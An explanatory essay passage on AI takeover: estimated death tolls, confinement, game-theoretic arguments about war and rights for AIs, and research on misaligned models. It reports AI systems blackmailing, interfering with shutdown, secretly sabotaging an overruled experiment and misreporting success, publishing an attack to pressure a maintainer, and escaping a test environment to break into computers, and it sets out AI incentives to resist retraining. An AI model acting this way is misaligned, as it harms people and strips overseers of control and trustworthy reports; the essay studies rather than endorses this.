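In a footnote, Soares claims that killing people is much easier than keeping them under surveillance. Killing everyone would end any attempts to build a rival, while surveillance would have to catch every attempt for as long as people existed, even as clever people looked for ways around it. If each attempt had a 0.1% chance of getting through, and people made 3,000 over the centuries, the probability that at least one got through would be about 95%.

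Guarding people may be easier than this suggests. Building advanced AI currently takes huge numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. An AI that owned every chip factory could confiscate the existing hardware and make sure that nobody made more, without needing to read people's minds. One person who replied to Soares pointed out that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every human, and that running them would take few resources compared with feeding the human. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from people below one in a billion by using less than a trillionth of its resources on security.

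Soares can accept all of this. Guarding people might take only slightly more resources than killing them, but an AI with no regard for people has no reason to use even that little extra. His conclusion follows if the AI's regard for people is exactly zero, but it may fail if the AI cares even slightly. The case is different for an AI only a little stronger than humanity, which would not yet have the resources to guard everyone and could lose a war against humanity.

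### The price of sparing people

Christiano's main complaint is that Soares never works out how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guesses that it would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's resources. Most of the loss from sparing people would come from delay, since the AI would have to hold back its industry to keep Earth habitable. He thinks this would slow it down by something like a month. If the number of galaxies within reach fell steadily to zero over ten billion years, an AI that set off a month late would lose about one part in 120 billion of what it could have reached.

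A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend a far larger share on things they hardly care about, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be messy too, and sees no good reason to be confident that it would care nothing about the civilisation that made it.

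He still puts the chance that a takeover kills billions at about 50%, mostly for reasons other than indifference. AIs at war with one another might have to grab resources immediately, since a few days' lead could decide who wins. A weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down. An AI might also want something that leaves no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre.

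Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no regard for people, and that he had not thought much about the other cases. But he thinks that making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny amount, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

He and Yudkowsky explain why in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), another page of the supplement to their book. They imagine an AI with billions of preferences that will spend a billionth of the universe on one of them, "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. Even if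 the AI was fond of people, its other preferences might lead it to edit them, just as people who love nature might, if they could, edit out the larvae that eat their hosts alive.

Christiano thinks this makes kindness look more fragile than it is. If people tried to help weaker creatures, and the creatures complained that the help would kill them, most people would try something else without needing a complete theory of what the creatures would want on reflection. Soares said during this exchange that he had moved somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing people and warp them instead of killing them.

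Christiano is more convincing on whether people would survive, provided that the AI listens to objections roughly as people do. The only evidence that it would is that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are a little kind, and that language models learn from human writing. Soares and Yudkowsky are more convincing about what life would be like for the survivors, because few of the ways an AI could care slightly about people would give them a future they would choose.

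### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, put numbers on these considerations in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. All his figures assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so they don't measure how likely a takeover is. He counts people as dead if an AI effectively turns them into different people without their informed consent. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death of every human within 300 years.

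He first estimates the chance that people survive the AIs' industry. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were extremely impatient or were racing one another. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, or about 70%. He raises this to about 75% because the AIs might care a great deal about keeping people alive, or might not want to expand quickly. That leaves a 25% chance that their industry kills a large share of humanity, before he counts other causes.

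| Cause of death | Chance that a large share of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| The AIs' industry | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if industry does not cause extinction | No figure, but 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The extinction figures come to about 23% if the causes do not overlap, and Greenblatt uses 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die on average. The expected share of people who die is therefore:

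25% × 100% + 75% × 35% = 25% + 26% = 51%

This is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which everyone dies and others in which hardly anyone does. It doesn't mean that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

Greenblatt thinks the takeover itself could kill almost nobody or most people. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he points out that human coups tend to kill only a small fraction of a country's population. Readers objected that coup leaders need people to rule over, while an AI with enough robots does not, and that an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that mass killing early on would provoke a stronger response, whereas an AI that gained control gradually could wait until killing made little difference to its chances. His reply is convincing if the AI has time to wait, which it wouldn't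 if it expected a rival to strike first.

The 85% figure matters most. One reader on Redwood Research's site would go no higher than 10–15%, arguing that developers who could give an AI a lasting concern for people could probably have prevented the takeover as well. If we use 12.5%, the midpoint of that range, and leave out the later adjustments, the AIs' industry would kill a large share of people in nine out of ten takeovers.

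Greenblatt's 85% includes cases in which the AI itself does not care about humans but somebody else does. Aliens it expects to meet might offer it something in return for keeping humans alive. It might also engage in "acausal trade", in which parties who can never communicate each work out what the other would do and act as if they had made a bargain. In a later comment, Greenblatt attributed perhaps 60% of his optimism to trade of either kind, and put the chance that the AIs themselves would care enough at about 35%. Someone who accepts the 35% but finds such trades too speculative would expect industry to kill a large share of people in roughly 70% of takeovers. By then Greenblatt had also raised his estimate of the chance that industry kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and he now put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%.

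Another reader doubted that slight concern would help even if the AI had it. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of her money on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe is at least one galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, so an AI that mildly preferred a living Earth to a dead one might still prefer an extra galaxy to a living Earth. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of concern, one that leads an AI to give up a small share of whatever it has, however rich it becomes. He thinks people often have this kind of concern. Even people who try hard to maximise the total amount of good would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

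The reader is right that an AI could weakly prefer to spare people without being willing to make small sacrifices for them, and that sparing them is a small sacrifice only for an AI that measures it as a share of its wealth. Greenblatt is right that humans often measure sacrifices that way. No one knows whether training would make an AI do the same, and a great many lives depend on it.

### Everyone or almost no one

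John-Clark Levin, writing on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gave a much higher figure and expects about 89% of people to die if there is a takeover. He thinks an AI would be unlikely to kill billions of people and then leave the rest in peace, because people who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back. Either they would defeat the AI in time or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Armies, hospitals and electricity grids also tend to keep deaths down until they collapse, after which deaths rise sharply.

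He draws a loose comparison with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody. Of those that do kill someone, about half kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill something like a third or a half, because few combinations of speed and angle do that much damage and no more. He thinks similarly few combinations of ability and intention would lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity. He also expects a rogue AI to be less rational than Greenblatt assumes. When current models defy people, he writes, they have usually lapsed into something like delusion or malice. An AI in that state might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests and sparing them would have taken few resources.

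Overall, Levin gives a 29% chance that people die out or that a tiny remnant survives in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. He does not show how he gets from these figures to 89% as the expected share of people who die in a takeover, but they fit if nearly all of the 63% consists of futures without a takeover. Takeovers then make up the other 37%. If about half of humanity dies in the 8% of cases, the expected share is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%.

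On that reading, much of the gap between the two estimates comes from takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Greenblatt thinks an AI might well seize power and spare nearly everybody, while Levin's figures give this almost no probability. Levin's arguments give good reason to expect middling death tolls to be rare, but much less reason to expect everyone to die. Death tolls could cluster at almost none and all, with almost none more common, as they do in airliner accidents.

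Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic than either of them. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* (2025), they call it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, but they do not claim to be certain. They compare the title of their book to shouting that a friend will die if he drinks poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save his life, perhaps leaving him paralysed.

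### Why an AI might confine people

An AI might keep people alive in confinement to contain a threat, to preserve them using few resources, or to protect them from themselves. The conditions would be very different in each case.

An AI that wanted to contain a threat from people would need some reason to confine them rather than kill them, since killing would take less effort. It might care about people slightly, or need some of them for a while. Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transitional period. People the AI spared only for that reason would be in danger once the period ended.

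An AI in control might not need prisons to confine people. It could limit humanity to the technology of 1940, before electronic computers, and otherwise let people run their own towns, marry and argue about politics. It would have to inspect workshops and stop anyone who started to make chips. Soares thinks an AI is unlikely to keep people at a low level of technology forever, but he agrees that nobody should describe that outcome as humanity dying.

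An AI that cared about people only slightly might save them but not their planet. Greenblatt thinks that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people alive in shelters would take even less. In the comments, he describes how the AI could expand at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause to round people up, and then resume expanding as the environment outside collapsed. The pause would probably last less than a month. Leaving Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would probably take up to a year. A few decades later, the AI could give the survivors their own star while sacrificing almost nothing, because it would no longer be in a hurry.

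Scanning people's brains and running them as software would take even less, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources. People disagree about whether anyone would survive this. If the AI scans people without their consent, Greenblatt counts them as dead only if they would still object after thinking it over. One reader replied that many people, including religious people who hope for an afterlife, would find the prospect more frightening than ordinary death.

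Some people hope that an AI would keep humans because they are interesting, as zoos keep animals, or because they are part of its history. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI with a taste for interesting minds could use the same matter to build minds more interesting than ours. An AI that valued its history could store records of people's brains without keeping the people alive. In the most plausible story they know in which humans live on, an AI sells such records to distant aliens, who run copies of the humans for their own purposes, though it would be debatable whether everyone had really died.

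An AI that confined people for their own protection would have to care about them a great deal, but more about their safety than their freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the possibility of an AI that separates people to stop them from killing one another. Two science fiction stories develop the idea further. Each contains an argument, though fiction is not evidence of what an AI would do.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots arrive in an American town with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over driving, cooking and carpentry, because people might hurt themselves, and they operate on the brains of those who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy them but fails, and after they operate on him he is cheerful and no longer remembers why he wanted to destroy them. The hero ends the story with nothing to do but sit with his hands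 folded, insisting that he is happy so that the robots will not operate on him too. Williamson argues that nearly everything worth doing carries some risk, so a machine that has to prevent all harm, and whose orders nobody can change, will end up forbidding nearly everything.

In Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), AIs confine humanity so gently that hardly anyone notices. Four Machines plan the world's economy, and they must not harm humanity or let it come to harm. A senior official finds small errors in their work, such as a canal that falls behind schedule, and suspects sabotage by a movement that opposes the Machines. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, realises that the Machines are making the errors on purpose, each time to deprive an opponent of a job or some influence. They have concluded that humanity would suffer without them, so they protect their own position.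 Calvin welcomes this, saying that people were always at the mercy of economic forces and wars they did not understand. Asimov argues that an AI whose only ultimate goal is human welfare can still have reason to hold on to power as a means to that goal.

The makers of these machines came much closer to success than the makers of an indifferent AI would, because they gave their machines a strong and lasting concern for people, though they got the details wrong. Such a machine would use whatever resources it needed to keep people safe. So someone who expects alignment to go mostly right has more reason to worry about overprotection than about extinction. They also have more reason for hope, since developers who could give an AI that much concern for people might also be able to make it care about freedom, or leave themselves a way to correct the mistake.

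### Why survival could still be a catastrophe

Losing power to AI can be an existential catastrophe even if people live comfortably. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents comfortable disempowerment as a likely result of how companies now develop AI. People treat farm animals badly because they want something from them, but a superintelligence would not need anything from people. Even if it cared about people no more than they might care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it could still give people an excellent life with a small allowance of resources.

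The allowance would never grow, however. The essay estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach about four billion galaxies, while people might get the matter around a single star. They could never become the equals of the AIs in charge, and their civilisation would end sooner than it otherwise might. Even if humanity waited 1,000 years before building superintelligence, it could still claim most of those galaxies, so on this view the loss would be enormous and avoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly call it a tragedy for humanity to end up in "a terrarium" when it could have filled the stars with life.

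Confinement counts as an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent. If people regained control after a century, they would have suffered terribly but could still achieve most of what they might have otherwise. Under permanent confinement, they could never correct any mistake in the AI's idea of a good life, however much wiser they became.

One reader told Soares that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about the loss of distant galaxies. The reader said it would be deceptive to frighten people with near-certain death if death was not nearly certain, and compared this to a climate campaigner falsely saying that a missed emissions target would soon kill everyone. Soares rejected the charge because he does expect people to die in the ordinary sense. Still, the reader's point is sound as a rule for public debate, and anyone who mainly fears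 disempowerment should say so.

People can also object to permanent confinement without caring about galaxies. Those confined could never again choose their government, leave the place where they lived or overrule a bad decision, and many people have risked their lives for those freedoms. Whether losing them is nearly as bad as extinction is a question about values, which better estimates of the death toll would not answer.

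Greenblatt thinks the exact death toll should make little difference to what anyone does, because whether a takeover would kill 25% of people on average or 90%, people would lose control of their future and that future would probably be much worse. Christiano finds the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%, and Levin agrees that the disagreement matters little for most people's decisions. If the chance of a takeover is 5% and eight billion people are alive, Greenblatt's estimate implies 200 million expected deaths and Levin's implies about 356 million. These figures differ by less than a factor of two, whereas Carlsmith's low and high values for his premises produced results that differed by a factor of about forty. Knowing how likely a takeover is therefore matters much more for policy than knowing how many people it would kill.

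The death toll still matters for some decisions. Failed takeover attempts could kill many people, for instance by starting a pandemic. Greenblatt points out that some measures could therefore save lives even if they did not ultimately prevent a takeover. The death toll also matters to people who want advanced AI soon because it might cure diseases that will otherwise kill them. Some might risk comfortable confinement for a longer life, but they would have much less reason to accept the same risk of death.

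## Could acting on the fear provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent?

An AI about as strong as humanity could lose a lot by fighting, so it would have a reason to bargain that an AI that had already won would not. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks what the two sides would do if they were similarly strong and their goals conflicted. He draws on research into wars between states, which often begin even though a deal would have left both sides better off. If the same is true of AI, some of the steps people take to protect themselves out of fear could make war more likely.

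### Why both sides should prefer a deal

Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, associated with the political scientist James Fearon. Two sides want the same resources, which for people and AIs might include electricity, land and computer chips. They can agree on how to divide them or fight, in which case the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed.

Suppose that the AI side would win with probability 0.6, and that war would cost each side a tenth of what is at stake. Counting the whole pot as 1, each side can expect the following from a war:

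- AI side: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5
- People: 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3

The AI side prefers any share above 0.5 to fighting. People prefer any share above 0.3, so they would accept the AI side getting anything less than 0.7. Both sides therefore prefer any split that gives the AI side between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of that range, 0.2, equals the two sides' combined losses from war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

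Neither side needs goodwill for this to work. But peace in the model does not guarantee safety. A deal that gave AIs more than half of the world's resources would avoid a war, but many people would still regard it as a disaster.

### How deals fail

A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose the fighting itself would leave each side worse off by 0.1 of what is at stake. If the AI side puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it will not accept less than 0.7 of the stakes. If people put the AI side's chance at 0.4, they will not offer it more than 0.5. No deal is possible once the two estimates differ by more than 0.2, the combined loss from fighting.

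Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its odds of winning, and there are no earlier wars between people and AIs to learn from. Many people may also keep thinking of AI as a docile tool and assume that humans are bound to win. Both sides also have reasons to bluff. An AI, for example, would want to look strong if it sought concessions and weak if it expected people to shut it down.

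Wars also get worse when the sides have no obvious limits to agree on. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that enemies often hold back without negotiating, for example by stopping at a coastline or not using poison gas. Each side keeps to the limit because it expects the other to do the same. In Goldstein's illustration, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. A side that fights without limits against a restrained enemy gets 0.3, and the enemy gets nothing. Both do best when both hold back, but a side that expects total war does better by fighting one too.

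Such limits tend to work when both sides have similar things to lose. AIs might have no civilians or cities, and their data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating limits artificially, for instance by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, or by publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. Governments seem unlikely to do either. A lack of limits mainly makes a war more destructive, but a side that expects total war also has more to gain from striking first.

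### The reason to strike first

In a commitment problem, two sides would gain from a deal, but neither can trust the other to keep it later. Shifting power creates this problem. Suppose the AI side would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war in five years with probability 0.8, and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting at either time. By fighting now, people can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If they wait, the AI side will be able to insist on at least 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, which leaves people 0.3 at most. If most of what is at stake lies in the future, people do better by fighting now.

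The AI side would gain by promising people 0.6 forever, since it would keep 0.4 and can expect only 0.2 from a war today. But in five years it could get 0.7 by fighting, so people have no reason to believe the promise. The AI side can also work this out, and may attack before people do.

Goldstein's examples of preventive attacks include Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. He also cites later work by Fearon suggesting that two rational sides can often keep adjusting a bargain while power shifts gradually, so sudden shifts are the most dangerous. AI could cause sudden shifts if a new model has abilities that its predecessor lacked altogether, or if AIs start to improve AIs.

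Fear of future AI gives people a motive to act against today's systems, even if they believe those systems are harmless, because stronger successors could not be held to any promise. Even a modest precaution, such as an off switch, can run into this problem. An AI that agreed to have one would be weaker in every later negotiation, so it would have reason to refuse, much as a country might refuse to give up high ground from which its neighbour could attack.

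But preventive action can provoke an AI only if that AI exists, so a law that stops a company from building one leaves no AI to resist, however rival companies or states react. The argument is strongest against building a powerful AI with its own goals and planning to shut it down if it misbehaves.

### What an AI expecting shutdown has to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that present law makes this danger worse because it treats an AI as its owner's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would replace it with one that shares 80%. By the logic of instrumental convergence, the old AI has reason to resist deletion and retraining. If it resisted, the police and perhaps the army would side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to treat people in general as opponents.

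In their model, each side can either attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking total control of it. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack. Each ends up with a payoff of 1,000, when each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to delete it.

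An AI might try to escape or ask for legal rights instead of attacking. The essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* points out that people would probably take either as a sign of danger and call for stricter controls. Those controls would give the AI more reason to escape.

### Would rights make peace pay?

A treaty in which people and AIs promised not to attack each other would solve little, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. A right not to be shut down would help the AI only at people's expense, and Salib and Goldstein think an AI would expect people to withdraw the right once it became burdensome enough. Even if people kept their word, the right would prevent war only with some payoffs. The AI must get more than 1,000 from obeying, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. That is possible if the two sides have 5,000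 to divide, but not if they have 3,999.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time to use for its own goals. Each deal is small enough for a court to enforce, and both sides gain from it. In the model, a trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful surprise attack.

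As evidence, they cite research finding less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive adds that an AI with savings has something to lose in a revolution, and that even an AI that wanted only paperclips could earn money to buy them. Guive concedes that an AI with the aims of a serial killer would probably rebel whatever rights it had.

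Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. They say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed before peace was worth more than attacking. But if each trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 in total, which is always less than the value of attacking. The result also fails if both sides know when trade will end. If everyone expected human work to be worthless to AIs by 2040, each side would have a reason to attack before then.

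Trade also does not remove the reason to attack an enemy who is about to attack. In the game with contracts, a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and hope that granting the rights would signal that people intend to cooperate.

The most serious objection is that rights would make AIs stronger. An AI could trade peacefully for years, buy computers and influence, and attack once it was sure to win. People might have had some chance against it while it was weaker, but by then they would have none. Salib and Goldstein reply that war was practically certain without rights, so at worst rights would delay it. They would also attach duties to the rights. AIs would have to report how they used their computers, and could not copy themselves freely, invest in weapons, or improve themselves without human oversight. People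 could also prepare a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if an AI attacked, so that even a victorious AI would lose something it valued.

These duties would help only if people could detect violations, which an AI might hide better than a person could. Without rights for AIs, war is practically certain in Salib and Goldstein's game only because of the payoffs they chose, and they accept that other reasonable payoffs would give a different game. Their comparison also starts after someone has built a strong, misaligned AI. They say it might be wise to forbid such systems until alignment improves, but they doubt that this is feasible and do not analyse it. Their proposal is therefore best understood as a fallback if prevention fails. A few enforceable contracts with an AI could then be worth trying, but a general right to accumulate property would be a much larger risk.

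### An AI too strong to bargain with

Goldstein excludes AIs far stronger than humanity from the bargaining model. He compares their position to that of people stepping on anthills, who have almost nothing to fear from a fight. Salib and Goldstein likewise say that an AI that could win with trivial losses, and had no use for human work, would have no reason to cooperate. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs that people consider for rights are already that strong.

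They think an AI would have to be extremely powerful before this applied. It would need to defeat people so quickly that they could not even destroy the things it wanted. It would also need to gain nothing by leaving some jobs to people while it did more valuable work. (Even then, as Yudkowsky's example of the horses shows, the work might not be worth what it takes to keep the workers alive.)

So the risk of provoking a war is a reason to be careful with AIs about as powerful as humans, if such systems exist for a time. It is not an argument against fearing superintelligence, because a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would have no more reason to spare those who had treated it well than those who had treated it badly.

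### Learning from stories about hostile AI

Fear could also do harm through what people write. The text that language models learn from includes novels about murderous robots, news reports about extinction and research papers about AIs that deceive their makers. A model might learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

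Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran what they describe as the first controlled test of the idea. They compared four language models trained on different material about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices and chose badly in one set and well in the other.

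The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. In one situation, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. The invented documents covered situations like 2,671 of these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks for which the researchers wrote no documents, to test whether any effect would extend to situations the documents didn't cover.

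| What the model read | Misaligned choices, questions matched by documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that hostile text does harm is weaker than the headline result suggests. Training on thousands of documents about misbehaving AIs for each matched question raised the rate of misbehaving answers by only six points, to 51%, and the effect did not spread to the other questions. Picking answers at random would score 50%, so the result hardly shows a preference for misbehaviour. Filtering the training data made a larger difference, but the filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as hostile stories, so nobody can tell which mattered. The researchers also could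 not afford to repeat the training to see how much the results varied by chance.

Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. With an added instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. This may be because bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has a clear concept of it. But when the researchers added the text about badly behaved AIs only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

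Choosing between two written answers is also very different from acting. These models were too weak to carry out a complicated plan, and the experiment did not test whether text about AI would give a more capable system lasting goals of its own.

In 2025, Anthropic reported related results from larger models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's 2026 report *Teaching Claude why* considers whether the training that followed the models' initial training on text had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to remove something they had already learned. When researchers ran a smaller version of that later training on a smaller model, the rate of misbehaviour fell only slightly. Anthropic concluded that the behaviour came largely from the initial training.

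Anthropic wrote on X that it believed the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But a technical post quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) says only that the model "most likely learned" the behaviour from science fiction. This is an inference, and the models could also have learned it from the countless accounts in their training data of threatened people resorting to blackmail. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to retrain the model on the same data without the stories about hostile AIs.

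The evidence that better training text helps is stronger. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AIs, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the tests reduced the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. A much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a dilemma worked equally well. Models that started out better behaved also stayed better behaved than the others through a later round of training. Anthropic says it still cannot rule out catastrophic actions by its models, and that these methods may not work on more capable ones.

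Futurism's *Blame Game* accuses Anthropic of blaming humanity for its own product's behaviour. The criticism is fair about responsibility, since the company chooses what its models read and how it trains them afterwards, but it does not show that Anthropic's explanation is wrong. The Next Web (2026) offers a more reassuring interpretation, in which Claude had no goal of survival and was only continuing a familiar story about a cornered AI. That may be true, but an AI with access to real email accounts could do the same damage by acting out a story as by pursuing a goal.

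None of this is a good reason to stop warning about AI. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, adding examples of AI behaving well worked far better than removing discussion of AI. These examples often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it. Developers can add such examples themselves, even late in training, without asking anyone else to keep quiet.

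## What do existing AI systems show about motive and ability?

The models that Tice and colleagues tested only had to choose between two written answers. Larger models can now send emails, run code and use the internet for hours without supervision. In 2026, some broke into the computers of real companies.

A harmful act alone does not show why an AI did it. An AI might interfere with its shutdown because it has a goal of staying in operation, because it is trying to finish a task, because its instructions conflict, or because it is imitating a familiar story. A lasting goal of survival or control would directly support the argument from power-seeking. A habit of finishing tasks no matter what would support it less, since the AI would seek power only when a task seemed to require it.

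### Blackmail and sabotage in fictional companies

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send email without asking anyone. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 usually threatened to expose him. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of test scenarios, and that misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals.

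The behavior looks like instrumental convergence, though the researchers built the scenario to produce it. They gave the model a goal, threatened it, revealed a damaging secret alongside the threat, and left it few ordinary ways to object. They acknowledged that this was contrived and said they knew of no such case in real use. The 96% rate was measured under pressure designed to cause blackmail, so it isn't an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail anyone.

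*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in new scenarios. In one, an AI research assistant at an AI company objects to an experiment that may remove another model's ability to report on its own inner states, and the project leader overrules it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run it secretly made the experiment have no effect, reported success, and admitted this only when the leader asked direct questions. Of the 11 other models, Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once and the other ten never did in 200 runs, though several often blocked or changed the experiment openly.

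Gemini acted on a moral objection that the scenario had supplied, not to protect itself or gather resources, so it resembled Asimov's Machines more than a paperclip-maker. That is still a problem for anyone who wants people to stay in charge, because an AI that overrides people whenever it judges them wrong is only as safe as its judgement. But Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted this scenario using Gemini and one Claude model, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

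Another case happened outside any test. A maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting the code. This required no ambition beyond getting a small job done.

### Tests of shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It still interfered in 7 of 100 runs when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

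In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a simpler explanation than a survival instinct. The model had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. When they added that allowing the shutdown came first, o3 stopped interfering. Palisade then tested more models and found that some, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even when the instructions clearly forbade it. How often models interfered depended heavily on the prompt's wording, including whether it made the shutdown sound like death.

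Ambiguous instructions therefore explain much of the result but not all of it. The rest is equally consistent with a model determined to finish its maths problems and one determined to survive. The difference may matter little to an engineer, since an off switch is unreliable if it works only when the instructions are well worded.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, criticised research on AI scheming in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it to work in the 1970s, when several teams believed they had taught apes to use language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of AI scheming have the same faults: researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe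 models in human terms, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda's extra sentence is the kind of control that the ape researchers lacked, and it explained most of what had seemed puzzling. The criticism is fair to much of the 2025 work. It is weaker against the 2026 incidents, because those involved real targets and investigators later reran them many times with the evidence altered.

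### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had left its test environment and, over five days, broken into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, an AI software company. It was apparently looking for the answers to its test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic searched its records and found four incidents in which Claude models had entered real systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected.

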